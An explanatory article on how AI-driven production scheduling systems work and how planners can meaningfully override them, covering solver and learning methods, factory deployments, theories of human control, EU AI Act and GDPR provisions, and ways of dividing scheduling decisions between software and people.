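# Human override and adjustment of AI-driven production schedules

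## How automated production scheduling works and where people intervene

Production scheduling allocates a factory's machines, people and tools to its jobs over time. A job is typically one customer order or one batch of identical parts. It consists of operations, such as cutting, drilling and painting, that must be done in a fixed order. Most machines can work on only one operation at a time. The schedule assigns every operation a machine and a start time. When a machine switches to a different product, it often needs a changeover, during which it produces nothing while someone swaps a die, cleans a vessel or loads another program. Jobs also have due dates. Scheduling is difficult largely because the sequence with the fewest changeovers is often not the one that meets the most due dates.

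In many factories, software called a scheduling system now assigns jobs to machines and times, but people keep the right to change the schedule. An operator is anyone on duty, in the office or on the shop floor, who has that right. A planner is the operator whose job is to prepare and release the schedule. An operator overrides the scheduling system by changing or rejecting one of its decisions.

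Job scheduling comes late in the planning process that Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Marrying math and mind*. A demand forecast leads to a master production schedule, which sets what the company will make, when and at which facility. Material planning then determines which raw materials are needed, and individual jobs are sequenced only after those materials arrive. Each level limits the next, so a schedule can be no better than the plan above it. Overrides on the shop floor cannot fix a shortage of capacity. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, points out that in an overloaded plant a good algorithm may reduce the share of late jobs, but the real problem is capacity.

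Once the schedule is made, dispatch puts the next job on the machine. *From Dispatching to Scheduling* (Klemmt, Kutschke and Schubert, 2017) describes this step at the chipmaker Infineon, where a person or a system has to work out from the schedule when a machine needs its next job, which lots belong to that job, which auxiliary tools to order and when to start the transport.

### Four orders on one line

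Suppose a single production line makes two product families, A and B. It starts with the tooling for family A in place, and a changeover between families takes 1 hour. Four orders are waiting, and all their materials are in the building.

A hard constraint is a condition that no valid schedule may break. Here the line can run only one order at a time, and the changeover hour has to come between an A order and a B order. A soft constraint is a condition that a schedule may break at a stated cost, and the due dates are of this kind. The objective function is the formula by which the scheduling system compares schedules, in this case a cost to make as small as possible:

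cost = Σ (weight × hours late) + 2 × number of changeovers

A weight sets how much one term counts relative to the others. B1 has weight 2, so an hour of delay on B1 counts as much as two hours on any other order. Finishing an order early does not improve the schedule's score.

| Order | Work (hours) | Due (hour) | Weight | Runs in the best schedule | Cost of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
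| A2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| B1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 10 to 12 | 0 |

The best sequence is A1-A2-B1-B2. The line changes over once, between hours 5 and 6, which costs 2. B1 finishes at hour 10, two hours late, which costs 4. The total is 6, and none of the other 23 sequences costs less than 7.

This schedule delivers the most important order late, and an operator who saw only the sequence might think this was an error. The obvious correction is to run B1 straight after A1. B1 then finishes exactly on time at hour 8 and B2 at hour 10, but the line must change back for A2, which finishes at hour 13, four hours late. With two changeovers, the total is 8. Whether the revised schedule is really worse depends on whether the weights are right, which the calculation can't show.

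### How the main kinds of scheduling system reach a decision

Dispatching rules are the oldest kind of automated scheduling and still very common. Whenever a machine becomes free, the rule ranks the waiting jobs and takes the top one. Klemmt and colleagues describe the method as intuitive, fast and able to handle complicated requirements, but it uses only current information and does not weigh future combinations. With "earliest due date first", the four orders run A1-B1-A2-B2, which needs three changeovers, makes A2 and B2 two hours late each, and has a total cost of 10. People can inspect the rule itself. Graphical tools let technicians write and edit rules without an IT specialist, and anyone can predict the effect of raising a job's priority. A rule alone does not give the operator a view of the coming shift, because it produces one choice at a time.

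Constraint programming and integer programming start instead from a description of the plant. Engineers define the decisions as variables, the hard constraints as conditions on those variables, and an objective function. A general-purpose solver then searches for the combination that scores best on the objective while meeting every condition. Integer programming expresses the problem in linear inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as "B1 before B2". Constraint programming works more directly with time intervals and removes start times that no longer fit. Both can rule out whole groups of sequences without trying each one, and if the search finishes, the result is provably the best for that description. The search often doesn't finish, however. Boasson (2007), in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, explains that for many scheduling problems the computing effort rises very steeply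 with problem size, so practical systems stop at a time limit and return the best schedule they have found. An operator can read and change the constraints, weights and data, and can see how the schedule scores. Finding out why one job was placed where it was is harder, because the placement depends on how all the constraints interact.

Evolutionary search is a metaheuristic, a type of method that explores the space of complete schedules (de Jong, Schelthoff and colleagues, 2024). The program keeps a population of schedules, recombines and alters them, and retains those with lower costs. For example, swapping the two middle orders in A1-B1-A2-B2 lowers the cost from 10 to 6. The method cannot prove that a schedule is the best possible, and two runs may produce different schedules. However, it can present several complete schedules with different trade-offs, and an operator can choose among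 them or change the objective function and run the search again. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, compared eight configurations of their hybrid search with four established evolutionary algorithms on 69 public test problems. The hybrids performed best overall, but the best method varied with the problem class and objective.

In reinforcement learning, the scheduling system learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulated plant, where good outcomes earn a numerical reward. The policy then places the remaining orders one by one, basing each choice on the schedule so far. Training is slow, but the trained policy produces schedules quickly. This kind of system is the hardest to inspect because its policy consists of a neural network's parameters, which an operator cannot read or edit line by line. People can still examine the finished schedule, the reward and the mask, a filter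 that blocks choices that would break a hard constraint. Changing the system's objectives is harder than changing a weight in a solver. Some policies accept new weights within the range covered in training, but Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, conclude that if the constraints or routing change, the policy must be adapted separately and checked again.

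Large language models, the newest addition, can take two different roles. One is to write the schedule directly. In *DScheLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to repair a schedule after a single disruption, such as a cancelled job. They tested it on 30 variations of a classic problem with six jobs and six machines, which a solver handles easily. 47% of the model's schedules were optimal and 73% were feasible, so more than one in four broke a hard constraint. The model is small by current standards, and larger ones may do better, but these results are a good reason never to release such a schedule without an independent check.

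The language model's other role is as a front end. It turns an operator's typed request into a change to the data or constraints, and a conventional search then computes the schedule. Grumbach and Görlitz tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a small synthetic factory. They ran eight requests three times each, including new rules, changed objectives and what-if comparisons, and all 24 sessions passed independent checks of the saved models and schedules. Operators need to inspect the saved change, because a fluent confirmation in the chat is not evidence that the right due date moved.

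Working installations combine these methods, which affects what a guarantee of optimality covers. For each system, Liu and colleagues ask whether a learned component fixes choices that the solver cannot later change. If it does, the solver's proof of optimality covers only the choices left open. A planner who sees "optimal" on the screen would want to know which part of the schedule it refers to.

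### What runs in factories today

Semiconductor plants, known as fabs, supply much of the first-hand evidence. Infineon began to standardise solver-based scheduling in 2012. Klemmt and colleagues report that five years later its framework was running at all of the company's wafer-processing sites and at selected sites for later stages such as testing. *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-layer system at Seagate's plant in Northern Ireland, which makes about a quarter of the world's recording heads for hard disks. A simulation-based module covers the whole fab and adjusts the priority of individual wafer steps, and separate integer-programming modules use those priorities to schedule each group of machines. The system receives fresh plant data every five minutes. *Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas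 Fab* (Adamson, Weinstock and colleagues) describes a system that Flexciton, which also supplied Seagate's, installed in the diffusion area of a Renesas fab in Florida, again with five-minute updates.

The best-documented case of reinforcement learning is Lenovo's largest laptop factory. *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the company's account of its own project, reports that the system covers 43 assembly lines and cut scheduling time from six hours to 30 minutes. It also reports that the order backlog fell by 20% and the fulfilment rate rose by 23%. These results are relative to a manual process, so they provide little evidence of how the learned policy would compare with a good solver. The factory can still adjust the balance between volume, changeover cost and fulfilment. Liu and colleagues note that planners also review and modify the schedules.

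The review, whose current text covers literature up to August 2026, is the most careful attempt to distinguish systems in use from those only promised. It finds four cases of learning-based scheduling systems in sustained operation: Lenovo's assembly planning, photolithography, naphtha cracking and fab scheduling. It adds Seagate as a solver-led case in continuous operation since June 2022. Five more learning-based systems reached only bounded trials, and four of those scheduled computing work, not manufacturing. Because the review selected its sources for their content, these cases do not show how common such systems are. The review also stresses that a system in regular use does not necessarily release schedules automatically, since a learned policy can run every day while a person approves each schedule.

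There is much less evidence below that level. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports a field test in an elevator door parts factory, where a learned policy shortened production time compared with the existing rule-based system, but the task was limited to two parallel lines and three robot operations. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) reports only simulation results, and its conclusion lists interaction with human expertise as not yet investigated. The language-model results above are also from research demonstrations.

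Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 29% of 600 executives at large companies reported using AI or machine learning at the facility or network level. That figure includes uses such as visual inspection and maintenance, and the share that involves scheduling is unknown.

### Re-solving, the frozen zone and the points of intervention

Production schedules change during a shift as machines fail, urgent orders arrive and operations take longer than planned. Re-solving means computing the schedule again after data, constraints or locks have changed. A lock is an override that fixes a job's machine, time or place in the sequence, and later re-solves must keep it in place. Infineon re-solves at fixed intervals of two to 15 minutes, depending on the work centre. Klemmt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the next run accounts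 for a breakdown automatically, with no special procedure. But an operator's manual change can disappear within minutes if the scheduling system has no record that it was meant to last.

Frequent re-solving would also be unworkable if every run could rearrange the next ten minutes of work, when a pallet is already on its way to the machine. MacCarthy describes how the room for change shrinks as an order approaches production. Scheduling systems can implement this with a frozen zone, the near-term part of the schedule that they no longer change automatically. If the zone covers the first three hours of the four-order example, A1 runs first whatever else arrives, and a re-solve can rearrange only the other three orders. A long frozen zone keeps the floor stable but makes the plant slow to respond. If the zone is too short, the schedule can change so often that it disrupts the people and suppliers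 who rely on it, a problem called schedule nervousness.

People can step in at several points in this cycle. They can correct the data before a run, such as an outdated processing time. They can change the constraints or the weights. They can move a job in the finished schedule, or refuse to release it. On the floor, they can run a different job from the one scheduled, which the scheduling system will register only at the next data update, if at all.

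Plants differ widely in how much they let people intervene. Lenovo's planners work on the schedule before it takes effect. At Seagate, after trial periods, schedules go to the fab without a separate step to reconcile them with floor conditions, and the plant validates them automatically. Konstantelos and colleagues list a marked reduction in manual intervention as one of the benefits. The main choice they describe for users is which groups of machines receive guidance from the fab-wide module. Later stages of the project go further toward automation. Steele, Elaoud and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution*, describe the aim as an "autonomous fab", with decisions aligned from supply-chain planning down to the individual tool.

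### Why the best schedule in the model can be wrong in the plant

A schedule is "optimal" if it scores best on the objective function among the schedules that the written constraints allow, given the data at the time of the run. The objective function, the constraints, and the data can each be wrong.

The scheduling system may lack data. Grumbach and Görlitz note that a machine may be free while the technician who prepares it is not, or an operation may be complete while the parts still wait for inspection. MacCarthy doubts that anyone can list all such conditions when scheduling, and thinks human judgement matters most here. Data about people is often missing too. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, find that conventional models treat workers as resources with a fixed rate of output, so a schedule becomes obsolete once fatigue slows them.

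The times used to compute a schedule can become outdated. Grumbach and Görlitz cite a manufacturer whose planning software received daily updates while conditions changed within the day, and whose employees repeatedly overrode its plans. In the four-order example, suppose a changeover now takes 2 hours because a lifting device is out of order. The sequence A1-A2-B1-B2 then costs 9 instead of 6, with B1 three hours late and B2 one hour late. It is still the best sequence, but the line cannot meet the delivery times promised to two customers.

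The constraints and the objective function may also fail to reflect the plant's requirements. At Infineon, some wafers must be scrapped if they do not reach their next step within a time limit. Sometimes no schedule can meet every limit, and a solver that treated the limits as hard constraints would then return nothing. Klemmt and colleagues therefore moved the limits into the objective function with a very high weight. The system now always produces a schedule, but that schedule can contain a violation that destroys material, so operators cannot assume that every released schedule is physically sound.

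*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) describes a milder case, in which domain experts judged generated schedules over 16 sessions. The experts found the schedules satisfactory overall but very dense. The objective function penalized lateness but not earliness, even when finishing long before shipment meant paying for storage. The start of one product could have moved by up to 1,440 minutes, a full day, without changing the objective value.

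Planners may also know of agreements that nobody has entered into the system. Azani and colleagues point out that planners have tacit knowledge that the software lacks, and that they can negotiate with the outside world. Suppose the customer for A2 has told the planner by phone that delivery by hour 13 is acceptable. The schedule rejected earlier, A1-B1-B2-A2, now delivers all four orders on time and costs 4 for its two changeovers, while the sequence on the screen still costs 6 and delivers B1 late. The solver made no error, but the planner had local knowledge, a relevant fact that the scheduling system lacked. Until someone enters the new due date, every re-solve will return the wrong schedule.

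## What makes an operator's control meaningful, in principle and in law

A planner who knows that the customer for A2 will accept a later delivery can help only if that fact reaches the schedule before the line starts the wrong order. The right to override does not guarantee this. The next re-solve may undo her change, she may see the schedule too late, or her manager may have made it plain that overrides are unwelcome. An operator has meaningful control over a schedule when five conditions hold:

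1. The operator can change what the plant does, and not just what the screen shows.
2. The operator knows enough to see a fault and to foresee what a change would do.
3. The operator has time to act before the plant carries out the decision.
4. The operator is able and attentive, with the skill for the task and in a fit state to use it.
5. The operator has reason to act when something is wrong, and does not do better by approving everything.

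### Two philosophical accounts of control

Most of this list comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a general account that takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On this account, a person can reliably prevent a harm, and so oversee effectively, if and only if they have four things: causal power (some available action would prevent the harm), epistemic access (they know of the danger and the action), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to). Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a plant that withholds any of those three from its planners cannot fairly hold them responsible for the schedule.

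The five conditions depart from this account in two places. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a circumstance that erodes knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. Here time is a separate condition, because a scheduling system that re-solves every five minutes sets a deadline that training can't extend. The fifth condition also concerns reasons more than intentions, because a plant can't inspect its planners' intentions but can change what happens to planners after an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on work design, supports this shift by suggesting that motivating and satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely, even though designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests.

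Each condition can be met to a different degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a person overseeing a robot that could crush someone needs different powers from a person reviewing university applications. For a production schedule, how fully the conditions must be met depends on how serious the consequences of a bad schedule would be.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, but its account is also intended for civilian systems. It sets two necessary conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with an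 image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error but was found to be detecting snow in the background. A delivery date is a more ordinary reason than the moral ones the paper has in mind, but the same test applies. The scheduling system in the four-order example responds to the date in its database. Nobody can distinguish this from responding to what the customer wants until the phone call about A2, after which the recorded date no longer matches the customer's wishes.

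Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers who built a fab's scheduling system know that it can release a schedule in which wafers exceed their time limit, but assume that planners check for this. The planners accept responsibility for the schedule, but believe that the software never allows such a violation. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but nobody is in control because no one person meets both requirements.

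The two accounts disagree about where control must lie. Sterz and colleagues examine the person assigned to oversight, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under meaningful control even if it does not follow the on-the-spot operator's wishes, as long as it follows the relevant reasons of designers, managers or legislators. They would also count changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes for self-driving cars, as improving control. On their view, a fully automatic production line with well-chosen constraints and a responsible engineer might be under meaningful control with no operator present. They also hold that control does not require good purposes, so a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. Sterz and colleagues would call an overseer with such intentions ineffective.

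For a factory, the accounts are more compatible than this suggests. The five conditions describe the operator on duty, and tracing adds a duty for the people upstream. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check, before taking over, whether the system will let him do what he may have to do. Designers must not make that check unduly difficult. Likewise, a planner starting a shift should be able to find out whether her locks will survive a re-solve before a lost lock causes a missed delivery.

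### Four cases

Suppose the planner drags A2 to the end of the sequence. Five minutes later the scheduling system re-solves and puts it back in second place, because the due date in its data is still hour 9. Unless the line started its changeover in the meantime, her override has changed nothing in the plant. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. The planner may have the knowledge, time, attention and motivation she needs and still achieve nothing. If a machine breaks down and the re-solve has to move her job, however, she still has control as long as she learns of the move in time to respond.

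In another plant, a re-solve changes 300 start times and the planner gets one button to approve them all. If the next re-solve is five minutes away, she has one second per change, and reviewing each for 20 seconds would take 100 minutes. She therefore lacks the time to learn what she is approving. Her power is also limited, because she can't reject one bad change without rejecting the other 299. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting software preselect the outputs that need review. This would help if, say, 290 of the changes moved a job by less than a minute. But the planner would then depend on the filter, and no one would review a fault that it missed.

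An operator who can only stop the line has real power over some outcomes. If a robot is about to injure someone, a stop button is what the operator needs, and Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive slam of the button as a self-controlled decision. But the same button is nearly useless for correcting a poor sequence. Stopping the four-order line for the first hour and then running A1-A2-B1-B2 raises the cost from 6 to 9, with B1 now three hours late, and the operator has no way to improve the schedule. Whether the first condition holds therefore depends on which fault the operator is there to correct. A plant that lists "emergency stop" as its means of human control over scheduling has not shown that its operators can correct a poor schedule.

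A lack of meaningful control is hardest to see from outside when a planner is blamed for every override that goes wrong but never for an approval. She may have a working lock function, good data, an hour to decide and 20 years of experience. Suppose she is 80% sure that an override would save a delivery. The plant would probably want her to make it, but she approves the schedule because overriding it carries a 20% risk of being blamed. Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance for this reason. It can make people more attentive, but people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output pass if they expect to have trouble explaining themselves. The same happens when roles conflict, for example if a planner's bonus depends on machine utilisation and the override would leave a machine idle.

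### Green's objection and three replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. People show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. When people do depart from an algorithm's advice, they usually make the result worse. Explanations often increase people's trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

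Green's main complaint is that if people cannot catch a system's errors, requiring them to do so makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had put the system's error rate at 96%, blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with the leaders and vendors who had chosen to use the system. The same could happen in a factory if a vendor advertises schedules that no planner could match and the contract makes the planner responsible for checking them.

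How much of this applies to production scheduling is uncertain. The evidence comes largely from courts, policing and other public services, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right, if anyone ever does. A planner often sees the result the same day and may have information that the scheduling system lacks. Green's evidence also includes an exception, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

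Green also argues that an algorithm that ignores something important should be changed or, if that is impossible, no longer used. Changing it makes sense for A2, since entering the new due date is better than moving the job by hand every five minutes. But requiring factories to stop using a system they can't fix is too strict in most cases. If MacCarthy is right that nobody can list every relevant condition in advance, every scheduling system will omit something, and abandoning it would lose many good schedules to avoid a few bad ones.

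Green's remedy is better institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that case. A private factory has no comparable public, but management, the safety department and worker representatives could demand the same document before a scheduling system goes live. The advantage is that people with the authority to reject the whole arrangement would examine it, whereas a planner can only reject individual schedules.

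Another reply is to test the oversight. Green calls the achievable quality of human oversight an open empirical question, and Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which people did find errors and in which training on faulty outputs helped. A claim that planners check every schedule is easy to test, for example by putting known errors in trial schedules. The remedies need testing too. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures worth evaluating, but Sterz and colleagues fear that such requirements may discourage justified overrides. A plant would have to test which effect is larger there.

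Giving people a narrower task may also help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. However, the guarantee applies only where there is a correct answer, and a schedule rarely has one. A shortlist can also exclude the option that a planner with local knowledge would favour. On the old data, A1-B1-B2-A2 is the third-cheapest of the 24 sequences, so a planner choosing from the two cheapest would not see it.

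These replies weaken Green's conclusion more than his warning. His argument is strongest when a plant would not trust a schedule without a reviewer, because the review then has to catch real faults, and someone should be able to show that it does.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed legal version of these conditions is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop or market these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include late orders as such. Paragraph 3 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system or to identify measures for the deployer, the company that uses it.

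Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column gives examples for a scheduling system that also assigns workers.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | knows that the system has no data on a worker's recent injury |
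| 4(b) | remain aware of automation bias | checks today's assignments although last month's were sound |
| 4(c) | interpret the output correctly | knows that "optimal" refers only to the written objective |
| 4(d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | gives a task to someone else, and the next re-solve keeps the change |
| 4(e) | intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | halts automatic release and continues with the last approved schedule |

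Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of this list with their own conditions. Clauses (d) and (e) correspond to power and self-control, and (a) and (c) to knowledge. They find clause (b) out of place because it singles out one psychological effect among technical requirements, when exhaustion, motivation and other biases also matter. Clause (b) also imposes a weak duty. A notice on the screen might make planners aware of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

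The list has gaps that matter for scheduling. Sterz and colleagues note that it covers the system's output but not its input, and outdated processing times are a common reason for bad schedules. They also find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions. Paragraph 4 does not mention time either. The planner with 300 changes and the planner who fears blame must therefore rely on the general word "effectively" in paragraph 1, and on Article 26(2), which obliges deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Technical standards should eventually make these requirements more specific, but their delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules.

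### When scheduling counts as high-risk

Most factory scheduling falls outside Article 14. Annex III, point 4(b), of the Act covers AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to make decisions affecting the terms of their work. Assigning B1 to line 2 at hour 6 does none of these, even though a worker has to run the line. A simple dispatching rule may not count as an AI system at all, because the Act's recitals exclude systems based on rules defined solely by people.

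The legal position changes when the schedule depends on who the worker is. A system that gives urgent orders to the press operator with the highest output last month allocates tasks based on individual behaviour. Pereira and colleagues describe a sensor network that predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers at a real manufacturing site, and they want such estimates to drive scheduling decisions during the shift. That use would probably fall under point 4(b), however good the intention. It is less clear whether point 4(b) covers a system that applies the same standard fatigue curve to everyone, or one that checks only whether a worker holds a welding certificate. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before marketing the system.

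A scheduling system can also be high-risk as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this category. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify, and neither does a system merely because it operates inside a regulated product. To be high-risk under Article 6(1), the system must also belong to a product that requires a third-party conformity assessment. Ordinary sequencing is performance optimisation, but software intended to keep a robot cell idle while a technician is inside would have a safety function, even if sold as part of a scheduling package. The Omnibus also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation,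 so the builder of such a component must check those rules too.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the start dates in the new Article 113 as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I, Section A. The Slovenian regulator's guidance, AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the same dates, which replace 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union also places a lighter duty on companies that provide or deploy any AI system, whatever its risk category. They must now take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure a sufficient level.

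### Nominal review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would not normally cover the order of jobs on a machine, but it might cover an automated allocation of work that determines someone's pay.

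Green points out that, read literally, "solely" lets a company escape the rule by having someone click "approve". This gives companies an incentive to add rubber-stamping, the approval of automated decisions as a formality with no check that could change the result. European data protection authorities have rejected the literal reading. Their joint guidance requires oversight to be more than a token gesture, and the UK regulator takes the view that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

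The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. It also required Ola to explain the logic of automated decisions about its drivers. Losing access to a livelihood is more serious than being assigned a worse machine for a shift, so the rulings do not settle how Article 22 applies to a factory. They do show that a court may consider what a reviewer could do as well as whether there was one, so it would be hard to defend having a supervisor confirm 80 worker assignments without seeing the reasons for any of them.

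Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect solely automated. Green objects that overrides cannot fix a bad algorithm and only make it look acceptable. In scheduling, frequent agreement is also weak evidence of neglect, because a good system should give planners few reasons to intervene. The override rate, the share of automated decisions that operators change or reject, can be low whether operators review decisions carefully or not at all.

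### Machine safety stays outside the schedule

An override of the schedule must never disable a machine's safety functions, such as guards, interlocks, light curtains and emergency stops. EU machinery law requires the emergency stop, for example, to remain available and operational in every operating mode. The scheduling system and the operator may decide which job a machine should run next, but the machine's safety controls determine whether it may safely start. If the planner locks B1 to start at hour 4 and a guard is open then, the machine must stay still. The scheduling system then receives the delay as new data, and the next re-solve must work around it, regardless of the order's weight or who placed the lock.

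## Dividing decisions between the scheduling system and people

A planner can't meet the five conditions for every decision that a scheduling system makes in a shift. There are too many decisions, and some take effect within minutes. A plant therefore has to choose where to spend her attention, and it should choose separately for each kind of decision, because next week's load on a line and the next job on a press have little in common. Each decision can run in one of four modes:

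- Propose: the scheduling system offers one or more options, and a person chooses one or makes another.
- Approve: the system prepares a complete decision and releases it only after a person accepts it.
- Veto: the system releases the decision at a set time unless a person stops it.
- Audit: the system acts at once, and people check its decisions afterwards.

The modes differ most when nobody responds. Under propose and approve, the plant then continues with the old schedule, while under veto and audit the new one goes ahead. Requiring approval is cautious only if the old schedule is safe to continue. For example, if a batch must reach its next step within 20 minutes or be scrapped, and the scheduling system proposes moving it forward while the planner is at lunch, waiting for her approval ruins the batch. Under veto, if nobody is watching the screen during the veto window, the change takes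 effect without prior review, as it would in audit mode.

Propose and approve modes also differ in who chooses the schedule. A planner in propose mode must compare options to get a schedule, while in approve mode she can accept one without comparing any.

### Choosing a mode for each decision

The first step is to list the decisions by horizon, from the weekly load to the job that starts in ten minutes. For each, the plant records how soon it takes effect, how hard it is to reverse, how much harm a mistake could do, how often local knowledge changes the answer, and how many such decisions there are. For an invented plant with eight lines, the list might look like this:

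| Decision | Takes effect in | A mistake means | Local knowledge matters | Number | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's load on each line | 3 to 7 days | overtime, with time to correct it | often | 8 a week | propose |
| Tomorrow's sequence on each line | 12 hours | extra changeovers or a late order | sometimes | 8 a day | approve |
| Changes to this afternoon's sequence | 2 to 4 hours | the same, with less time to correct it | sometimes | 10 an hour | veto |
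| Next job, all candidates using the same tooling | 10 minutes | a short delay | rarely | 200 a day | audit |
| Next job, with a risk of ruined material | 10 minutes | a scrapped batch | rarely | 2 a day | approve, if the batch can wait |

The time available is the first thing to consider when choosing between approval, veto and audit, because it can rule some of them out. If a proper check takes longer than the time left, people can't make an informed decision to approve or veto a change. The plant can then accept auditing changes afterwards, or it can move the human decision earlier, for instance by having the planner decide each morning which orders the system may swap.

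A scheduling decision can become harder to reverse within the hour. While A1 is running on the four-order line, an operator can swap A2 and B1 without wasting any work. Once the line has changed over to family B, running A2 first requires an hour to change back and another hour to return to B. The swap could therefore move from veto mode to approve mode at the changeover.

When a decision takes effect quickly and could do serious, irreversible harm, the plant should restrict the options in advance, with a hard constraint and an agreed fallback for when no valid schedule exists. None of the four modes suits such a decision, because nobody has time to approve or veto it and an audit comes too late.

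To find out how often local knowledge matters, the planner can record for a month which of her corrections relied on a fact the system lacked. If a third of next-day sequences need such a correction, she should probably choose the sequence herself. If only one in 200 does, a veto may be enough. The count depends on her having a way to learn such facts. MacCarthy describes field research in which planners spent little time generating schedules, since software already did that in most cases. Instead, they checked information, chased resources and dealt with problems before they reached the line. A plant that cuts planning staff because software now produces the schedule may lose its main source of local knowledge.

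### Why the division differs between plants

The same list would produce different modes in another factory. In *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks*, Wiers and van der Schaaf (1997) divide scheduling into sub-tasks and use models from cognitive psychology to decide which suit people and which suit software. Their framework centres on how this division depends on the type of production unit, the part of the plant to be scheduled. They illustrate it with four case studies, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of plants that did and didn't follow the framework.

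The best division of decisions depends partly on how much goes wrong in a plant. MacCarthy cites steel rolling mills as a sector with inherently unreliable processes. If a detailed sequence usually has to change before the next day, approving it the night before achieves little, and people should review it closer to the start of each job. In just-in-time production, where downstream stations pull work through the plant, MacCarthy considers the flow essentially self-regulating. The important decisions there concern how to load and balance the line, so planners should focus on those.

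Plants should also settle how to divide decisions between the system and people before they choose the software. In *Decision support systems for production scheduling tasks*, Wiers (1997) uses a five-step method: analyse production, analyse the planning task, redesign the task, design the decision support and implement it. He applied the first three steps to a large bulk terminal. A company that buys a scheduling system before deciding what its planners will do starts at the last step.

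Even within one plant, people may use the same powers differently. MacCarthy reports that Wiers observed four planners at a truck manufacturer and found that their decisions differed and that some showed nervous behaviour. In veto mode, a nervous planner could stop so many releases that she causes the schedule nervousness she is trying to prevent. Agreeing in advance on what justifies a veto would help.

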